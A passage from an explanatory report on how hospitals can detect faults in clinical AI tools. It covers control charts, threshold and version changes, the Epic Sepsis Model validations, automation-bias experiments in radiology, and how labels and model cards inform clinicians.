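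These charts can be used without anyone establishing the right answers, so they are practical for a busy hospital. However, they would not reveal the more dangerous fault in the example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75%. That fault lowers the odds of a flag by about 5%, and the charts are set to detect a fall of half.

Counting outputs works much better when a tool stops altogether. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself. A weekly email and control charts showed the team that two of them had dropped to zero runs a week. One of the two, which maps nerve pathways on brain MRI scans, stopped because the description attached to a series of images had changed at the scanner and the routing software no longer recognised the series. This algorithm normally runs about 29 times a week across the whole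 department, so a radiologist who saw no results for some days could easily have assumed that no suitable patient had come in.

If no radiologist reads the scans that a tool has called normal, the hospital has to create its own reference. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of them. The sample has to be large. In the example, 100 unflagged scans contain on average about 0.5 missed cases when the tool is working properly and 1.1 after its sensitivity has fallen, so a monthly sample of 100 would often contain none either way.

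Small audits can also give false reassurance. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a hospital audited its software twice and found a sensitivity of 84.6%, then 90.9%. The software analysed only 46 scans in the first audit and 40 in the second, and only some of those showed an embolism. If 13 did, each would change the sensitivity by nearly eight percentage points. A single case could therefore account for the improvement, which the researchers thought might have come from the tool adapting to feedback. Both figures leave out the scans that the software failed to process, 13 of 59 in the first audit and 6 of 46 in the second.

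All these comparisons assume that the radiologist's report is independent of the tool. At the second trust in the FAMOS study, readers accepted the software's findings more often as the sessions went on. Luis and colleagues point out that the readers may have been right to trust the software. But if readers come to rely on the tool, they will miss some of what it misses, and the hospital will count fewer of the tool's misses even though the real number hasn't changed.

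Reports of individual incidents cannot replace pooled data because they do not show how often a problem occurs. None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied includes the event's location, so an analyst could not even group them by hospital.

### Thresholds and software versions

A baseline applies only to one threshold and one version of the software. If the hospital in the example raises the threshold so that sensitivity falls to 75% and specificity rises to 95%, misses go from 4 to 10 a month, just as they did with the fault, while flags fall from 132 to 78. The tool is working as configured, so it is the setting that should be reconsidered. A radiologist who doesn't know about the change may report a malfunction that isn't there, or may welcome the drop in flags and not think about the misses.

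A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. After their test on old records, Kelly and colleagues ran the Google software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect the women's care. They had chosen the thresholds using data from around 2016, but the women were screened in 2023. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team changed the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

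The software ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Kelly and colleagues could spot the excess recalls within two weeks because recalls are common. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women over the whole trial, so a moderate loss of sensitivity would have taken far longer to show. The researchers note that drift is hard to detect when so few women have the disease.

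One threshold may not suit every machine, even within a single screening programme. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each of three types of machine reduced flagged examinations by nearly a third.

A software update can change a system's baseline even if no one at the hospital changes a setting. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a tuberculosis screening product on the same 2,708 X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. A laboratory test had found tuberculosis in 280 of the people X-rayed. The newer version gave nearly everyone a higher score, raising the median from 0.35 to 0.61, and the old threshold was no longer suitable.

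| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

With the old threshold, the new version would have found 17 more cases of tuberculosis but required 570 more laboratory tests. That may be worthwhile in some places, but a screening programme should make the choice knowingly, and a small laboratory could not cope with a sudden increase of a third in tests. The new version had a slightly higher AUC (0.78 against 0.76), so a supplier could truthfully announce an improvement while users saw a sudden rise in false alarms. With the threshold raised to 0.480, the two versions performed almost identically. The X-rays came mostly from people whom a radiologist had already identified as suspected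 cases, so the exact rates would differ in ordinary screening.

Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give little guidance on how a new version differs or how users should adjust to it. They contrast this with laboratory tests for tuberculosis, whose makers usually give a new version a new name. Software keeps its brand name, so a radiologist may not know that the product has changed.

American rules partly address this. Most devices carry a unique device identifier, and the manufacturer has to assign a new one to each new version. But the identifier is part of the labelling, and a clinician may never see it on the screen. US law also lets FDA approve planned changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can later update its model without a new submission. Such an update can be lawful and still change the number of alerts a ward receives.

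Clinicians need to see the current threshold, the software version and the date either last changed. The threshold and version show which performance figures apply, and the date shows which baseline a case belongs to. When errors suddenly become more common, staff can first check whether the increase began before or after that date. For example, an update did not cause misses that began two weeks before it.

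FDA's draft guidance would also have manufacturers state in the labelling when a different setting is appropriate and how the system performs at each setting. If safe use depends on monitoring by the user, the labelling should explain the monitoring tools.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, the supplier of patient records, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals went on to use. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic's internal documents listed its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

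*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the first independent test, came from the University of Michigan. It covered 38,455 past hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and had a specificity of 83%. It alerted staff to 18% of all patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

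Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. The model could meet Epic's claim under Epic's definition but fall far short of it under the Michigan team's. Clinicians can use a stated sensitivity or AUC as a baseline only if it comes with a definition of a case and the latest moment at which a prediction still counts.

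Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning that should come before use, and that Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed more. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, quotes a statement in which Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same patients as evidence that the model added little, because they were only 7% of those with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate, and the model issued about 38 alerts in total for each of the 183 patients.

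Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that its customers could find accuracy figures on a company website. A nurse answering the alerts was unlikely to look there, and would have found an AUC of around 0.8 hard to apply. The nurse needed to know that about seven in eight alerts would be false. The model gave no alert for the patients it missed, so nobody on the ward had a reason to connect those cases with the model.

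Later studies of the same version confirmed that its performance depended on where and how it was measured. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two Houston emergency departments, where the same threshold of 6 produced alerts for only 4.9% of patients and the median warning time was zero minutes.

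*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before the patients had received tests or treatment. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. An alert based on such signs can be correct but give the doctor no new information.

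Epic had meanwhile replaced the model. The second version, from 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. It also uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, an international definition based on infection with organ dysfunction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes Epic as saying that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model.

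*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers calculated the score threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
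|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, but no single baseline fits every system. A score of 20 is above the threshold in Michigan and far below it at Emory. Oregon's rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis was three times MetroHealth's, yet a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The figures may slightly overstate the model's performance, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new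 version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The study also reports that Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had already met the sepsis criteria by then, so the model could not give a reliable warning for them. A doctor who knows this will not take a low score in that hour as reassurance or as a sign of a fault.

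The normal share of correct alerts depends on whether one counts patients or individual predictions, even within one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version with a threshold of 25. Of the patients it flagged at some point in their stay, 14.5% had sepsis, but only about 4% of all its positive predictions were correct. A ward should therefore expect roughly 14.5% of alerts to be correct if it silences repeat alerts, and roughly 4% if it shows them all.

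In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version of the Epic Sepsis Model, and more than 100 organisations still using the old version, which has the same name. In the four health systems, at thresholds that detected 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. One correct flag in ten is therefore normal for the old version but a reason to investigate the new one.

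## Whether clinicians notice AI errors and whether information helps

A doctor who knows how many errors to expect from a tool still has to notice them when they happen. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies give reason to doubt hospitals' hope that software and radiologists will catch each other's mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence.

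A clinician can discover a problem by spotting a wrong output, recognising that a case is outside the tool's scope, or noticing that the tool makes more errors than it used to. Experiments on automation bias usually test whether people can spot a wrong output. Researchers choose cases with known answers, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice.

### Wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans

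In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
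|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right and a very experienced one got five or six. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital could not use those cases to tell which radiologists would catch a mistake. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the breast look more suspicious than it was.

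These figures compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not reading with the system and reading without it. Part of the gap could therefore arise because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, though that is unlikely to explain all of the 37-percentage-point drop among very experienced readers. Still, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and a rating in the wrong category does not always change the woman's care.

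A University of Nottingham study published in July 2026 compared reading mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. The product was wrong on 28 of the cases, missing the cancer in 14 and marking areas that were not cancer in the other 14.

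On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the product. On the 14 cases with false marks, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not lead to more false alarms. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when unaided. Only two did so with the product, which marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

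Readers can examine a false mark and reject it, but when the product misses a cancer there is no mark to check. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the cases with missed cancers when they had the product, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but trusted the absence of a mark over their own suspicion.

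The Nottingham researchers call this a pilot study. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one woman in 100 in the London screening trial by Kelly and colleagues. All the readers worked unaided first, so anything else that changed in the six weeks would look like an effect of the product. But if they remembered any of the cases, that should have helped them find more cancers the second time.

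False AI marks on scans can mislead inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these ten scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

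The false marks included harmless variations that resemble an aneurysm, such as a slight widening where a small artery branches off. An expert can recognise these variations by looking at the marked spot. In the mammography experiment, the AI gave radiologists only a category for the whole examination, which may be why experience protected the very experienced ones less. But the aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune to false marks.

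AI support can still improve radiologists' overall results. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial of 105,934 people in the Swedish breast screening programme, in which reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Because a tool that is usually right can improve the results of people who are poor at catching its mistakes, a good overall result does not show that radiologists are an effective check on the software.

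### Explanations of the output

Many developers have tried to help users catch errors by explaining the output. For an image, the explanation usually highlights the areas that most affected the model's prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged, for each patient, how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

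Each clinician saw two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. Roughly half the clinicians also saw explanations.

| Help from AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | Up 4.4 points |
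| Biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | Down 9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect, and even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than without AI. The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it, so a model that was biased for one patient in five would have roughly no net effect on accuracy.

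The clinicians read cases in a survey and could not consult anyone or examine the patient. The experiment is still a fair test of the usual argument for explanations, because the model's errors had a pattern that an explanation might have revealed. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour says the difficulty is that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to decide whether that patch indicates pneumonia.

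Explanations of this kind also added little when the AI was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The increase from adding the image was not statistically significant.

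An explanation may be more useful if it gives the clinician something to check. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students on placement to attending physicians, to look for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on 24 chest X-rays. The AI's recommendation was wrong on six of the X-rays, and the researchers did not tell participants how often to expect an error.

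Half the participants could open an "evidence card" beside the recommendation. The card named a region of the X-ray to inspect and a sign to look for, such as fluid blunting the sharp angle at the base of the lung. It had no confidence score or highlighted image. When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. They also seemed less likely to accept a wrong recommendation without checking, although Han and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

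The study mainly measured eye movements, and looking at an X-ray for longer does not guarantee a correct reading. The researchers also used labels from a public dataset as the correct answers, so some of the "wrong" recommendations may have been correct. The result is encouraging mainly because the extra checking was clearest when the AI was wrong. If the card had merely given people more to look at, it should have had the same effect on every X-ray.

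### Warnings and stated error rates

Clinicians are more likely to get a general statement about accuracy than a card for each case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether such statements help. None of the participants were recruited as clinicians. The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, and the other two used 198 and 243 people from an online recruitment site.

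The participants imagined being clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and in the other the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten (17%), all with the same 60-to-40 split between the two colours. The researchers then switched the AI off for another 25 samples. The table gives the participants' errors on the type of sample the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, the figures average the two versions of the task.

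| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | It can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | It can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
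| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, 93% of the people who had read the warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. The warned group also made fewer errors. The results were much less encouraging in the third experiment, which used the same warning. About 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the others reported noticing errors. While the AI was on, both groups followed its incorrect advice about equally often, whereas people without AI help hardly ever made the same mistakes.

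People can therefore know roughly how often a tool is wrong and still miss individual errors. In the first experiment, the participants who got no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the truth than that of either informed group, but they made the most errors.

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, because people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read "80% correct". The evidence for this is thin, since the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group differed clearly only from people given no figure, and only in the second half of the period with AI help.

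It is hard to know how clinicians would behave in the same experiments. Their expertise could make them more confident in overruling a machine. But the participants could see the right answer by comparing two colours, whereas a subtle bleed on a brain scan is much harder to judge. The mammography results suggest that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Descriptions of known failures

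A statement such as "the software misses more bleeds if the patient moved" is more specific than an overall error rate because it applies only to some cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such statements on 225 paid online workers. Each worker identified fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help plus descriptions of where the AI did badly.

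Each person classified 30 items, ten of which came from two groups on which the AI performed much worse than usual. People given descriptions saw the AI's accuracy for that type of item beside each of these ten. The descriptions could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's failures on the described items and relied on the AI more for the others, where it was usually right. The descriptions did not change how trustworthy people rated the AI.

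Reliance on the other items matters because of the worry that stating limitations will put clinicians off a good tool. A general warning gives people reason to doubt every output, whereas a specific one also helps them identify the outputs they have less reason to doubt. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people who read an explicit warning about bias trusted a model less even though it was fair.

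Whether the information helped depended on how obvious the failures already were and whether people could do better themselves. A birdwatcher who learns that the AI confuses two species gains nothing if he can't tell them apart either. Similarly, in hospitals, a radiologist who learns that a tool often misses bleeds on blurred scans can read those scans more carefully, but a nurse who learns that a sepsis score is unreliable in the first hour may have no better way to judge the patient.

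The participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study were not clinicians, and the tasks were not medical. Participants also saw each description as they made a decision, and only on the items it covered. Radiologists read about a limitation in a manual weeks before they need the information, if they read it at all, so the results support well-timed descriptions much more than long lists in the instructions for use.

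Software could go further and withhold an output that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians from nine American states chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could need antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD, or any combination. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was likely to mislead them about at least one condition.

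The researchers showed 125 of the clinicians all the predictions. For the other 134, the software hid the harmful ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". On the conditions where the model's predictions were harmful, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions reversed part of this drop.

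But when clinicians saw the message, they left more patients who had a condition untreated for it than when no AI was involved, especially if they had not used AI in their own practice. Before starting, they had all confirmed that when a prediction was hidden, the AI "may or may not" have found the condition. Some may nevertheless have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. According to the researchers, leaving acute respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than unnecessary treatment.

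The experiment favoured the software, which used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real product would not have the correct diagnoses and would let some wrong predictions through. Even so, a message that the software did not analyse a case can affect the decision about that case, and manufacturers should test the message on clinicians before relying on it.

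Another way to inform users is to train them in advance. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's erroneous advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. General knowledge about AI therefore does not reliably protect physicians from being misled, though the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Cases outside the tool's scope

None of these experiments measured how well clinicians recognise out-of-scope cases on their own. Cabrera and colleagues displayed a description beside every item it applied to, and the software in the treatment experiment decided which predictions to hide. A radiologist whose stroke tool has processed a child's scan may get no such prompt, and would then have to know that the manufacturer intended the tool for adults, remember this while reading the scan, and check the patient's age.

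Spotting wrong outputs is only a partial substitute for recognising when a scan is outside a tool's scope. A tool not intended for children can give the right answer on a child's scan by luck, and a radiologist who checked only the answer would see no problem, even though the tool could be wrong on the next child. A radiologist who recognises that the scan is out of scope can disregard the result without working out whether it is correct.

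FDA's 2022 letter about stroke software and reports of people who relied on a heart-rhythm recorder during a heart attack suggest that some users overlook the limits of what a device is designed to do. But neither shows how often clinicians recognise these limits and act correctly.

Researchers could measure this with a small change to the usual experiment. They would show half of a group of radiologists a precise intended use statement, give the whole group scans that included some from children and some from scanners the statement doesn't list, and count how many of these unsuitable scans each half set aside. They would also need to count the suitable scans each half rejected, because otherwise a statement that made radiologists suspicious of everything would appear to work very well. The results would probably differ by type of limit, since a patient's age is easier to check than the version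 of a scanner's software.

### Tools that get worse

Most automation-bias experiments last minutes or hours, and the advice is equally reliable throughout, so they cannot show whether a clinician would notice a gradual loss of sensitivity. A calculation based on a thousand scans a month suggests that a radiologist working alone would struggle to notice one.

Vicente and Matute provide some indirect evidence on how precisely people judge an error rate. Students who had no information about the AI estimated its error rate well on average, but their individual estimates had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Among students who had read that the AI was 80% correct, the standard deviation was 24 points. The students had just seen 60 samples in a row and could work out the right answer to each. A radiologist who may learn the right answer weeks later, or never, is unlikely to do better.

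Reliance can also grow while people use a tool. In the first experiment, the students who were given no information followed the AI's mistakes more often in the second half of the assisted period than in the first, even though the task was short. Luis and colleagues saw a similar trend among their chest X-ray readers. If a tool works well for a year and then deteriorates, it may do so when its users are checking it least.

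People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. After the researchers switched off the AI in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning made its characteristic error on 24% of the relevant samples, four times as often as people who had never had its help. The warned group made the error on 15%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. If radiologists learn a tool's mistakes in this way, their reports will be a poorer standard for judging it, even when they read images without its help.

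Clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need to catch errors. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the patients or doctors could explain part of the fall.

Sánchez suggests that clinicians can recognise an output that contradicts what they see at the bedside but not a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients, and gives the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of a decline that nobody detected in routine use. The distinction is plausible, but the example does not establish it, because the University of Michigan's test did not show that the model had once worked better at that hospital. The case is better evidence that a poor tool can stay in use for years than that clinicians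 missed a change.

### How much to expect from an informed clinician

One can read these results as an argument for better information. The least effective interventions either gave users no information about the case in front of them, as with a general warning, or described how the model works without giving users a way to test its answer. Cabrera and colleagues got better results by showing a short description of a known failure on the items it applied to. The evidence card for chest X-rays led people to check when they needed to. On this reading, manufacturers have mostly supplied information in the wrong form and at the wrong time, and it is too early to conclude that clinicians can't use it.

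This reading is reasonable, but the best support for it comes from non-clinicians and from eye movements. Clinicians ask for more than facts about the device. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals, who said that their trust depended on local validation, transparency, institutional backing and clear accountability. Such interviews are useful for deciding what to tell clinicians, but they do not show that the information would help anyone catch an error.

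The other interpretation is that hospitals should not rely on clinicians' vigilance. Very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the third tissue experiment, participants who had read a warning made the same mistakes as the AI eight times as often as people working alone. Inattention was not obviously the cause, since most of them had noticed that the AI made errors.

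Information could help readers considerably without restoring their unaided performance. Of the cancers that the product missed in the Nottingham study, readers found 71% when working unaided and 39% when using the product. If a good limitation statement recovered half of that loss, readers using the product would find 55 of every 100 cancers it missed, which is 16 more than without the statement but 16 fewer than unaided. A safety case that assumed they would perform as well as they do alone would still be wrong.

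Watching for AI errors also takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. The Nottingham readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks from the product and 34 seconds on one with four or more. In the Swedish trial, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. A hospital could have additional radiologists check the software's results, but it would lose some of that saving.

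The Nottingham researchers put the main burden on suppliers, who should choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers because readers can often dismiss a false mark. But they also don't want more marks, which slow readers down. Suppliers cannot achieve both aims by moving the threshold, so they would have to improve the model. AuntMinnie also quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who wants radiologists to be more aware of automation bias and recommends particular care in preparing residents. Dratsch and colleagues' results support that recommendation, since the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead.

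Whether information helps clinicians depends on what they have to notice. A relevant, well-timed cue may well help them catch a single wrong output, particularly if they can check the answer independently. When the scan is of a child, the software can compare the patient's age with the manufacturer's limit more reliably than a busy radiologist can remember that limit. Detecting a gradual decline in the system's performance requires a count across many cases, which no amount of information about one case can replace, and the hospital has to decide who keeps that count.

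## Labels, model cards and on-screen information

A clinician can learn about an AI tool from its instructions for use, a model card, a one-page label, a training session or text in the software. Any of these could state that a stroke tool is only for adults. A radiologist reading a child's scan benefits from that statement only if they can see it or remember it at the time.

### Five routes to the clinician

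| Route | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Have room for every detail | Help only people who suspect a problem and go looking |
| Model card | Gives the main facts in a fixed order, so buyers can compare tools | Serves several kinds of reader, so a clinician has to skip much of it |
| Model Facts label | Gives clinicians one page, with warnings and local results | Needs someone to write and update it at each hospital |
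| Training before first use | Lets people practise and ask questions | Fades from memory, and goes out of date when the software changes |
| On-screen text | Can appear with the case it concerns | Has little space, and people stop reading messages that appear too often |

There is little direct evidence of how often clinicians read the instructions for AI tools. Many of the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues said that they or their coworkers would not have time to read up on a model. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) quotes a radiologist who assumes that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by whoever is responsible. A doctor who assumes this has no reason to read the instructions, but these are the opinions of a few people.

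Training can reach people who never open a manual. One of the Dutch clinicians thought doctors might remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day. But a hospital's head of IT told Goerss and colleagues that physicians in particular skip the familiarisation that AI systems need, such as adapting speech recognition to their own voice. Junior doctors on temporary contracts also take what they learned with them when they leave.

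On-screen text can be tailored to the current case. In its draft guidance, FDA suggests that designers ask what else users may be doing at the time and whether the people who interpret the output also operate the device. For example, if a warning about slice thickness appears only on the scanner's console, the radiographer will see it but a doctor who gets an alert on a phone will not.

### FDA's example model card

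Google introduced model cards as short records of a model's training data, uses and performance, mainly for other developers. According to Goerss and colleagues, few makers of medical AI use them yet, but several initiatives promote them, including the Coalition for Health AI in the US. The FDA does not require a model card, and presents the one in its draft guidance as an example rather than a template. The table covers the fields in the FDA's example, with related fields grouped together.

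| Field | Main reader | Use in detecting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, date of last update | Clinician | Shows which figures apply, and whether errors began after an update |
| Model architecture | Reviewer | None at work |
| Authorisation status, file number | Purchaser | None, though the number leads to the public summary |
| Intended users, intended use, indications | Clinician | Show whether a case is out of scope |
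| Instructions for use | Clinician | Show whether someone has mishandled the tool |
| Clinical benefits | Purchaser | None |
| Clinical limitations, need for supervision | Clinician | Show which results need a second opinion |
| Workflow phase, degree of automation | Purchaser and clinician | Help clinicians interpret a missing flag |
| Inputs and outputs | Clinician | Reveal a missing input or an impossible output |
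| Accuracy, with confidence intervals | Clinician and hospital | Gives the baseline for counting errors |
| Known biases or failure modes | Clinician | Show which errors to look for |
| Reproducibility | Hospital | Shows how much repeat results normally differ |
| Gaps in the data, inputs unlike the data | Clinician | Identify cases for which there is no baseline |
| Limitations of development or evaluation | Reviewer | Show how far to trust the baseline |
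| Evidence and test data | Reviewer and purchaser | Let a hospital compare its patients with those in the test |
| Methods for meeting user requirements | Reviewer | None |
| Potential risks | Reviewer and purchaser | Little, unless they name a condition |
| Local testing, ongoing monitoring | Hospital | Provide a local baseline and a way to detect drift |
| Reports of successes and failures | Hospital | Show whether other sites have the same problem |
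| Computing resources, software quality, change management, vulnerabilities | IT department | Little, though a record of changes can explain a sudden shift |
| Development data | Reviewer | Help a clinician judge an unusual patient |

About half of these rows are mainly or partly for clinicians, and they are scattered through the card. FDA says it based the rows' order on research with users, and that people find a digital card easier to take in if they can expand each section separately. A doctor could then go straight to the known failure modes.

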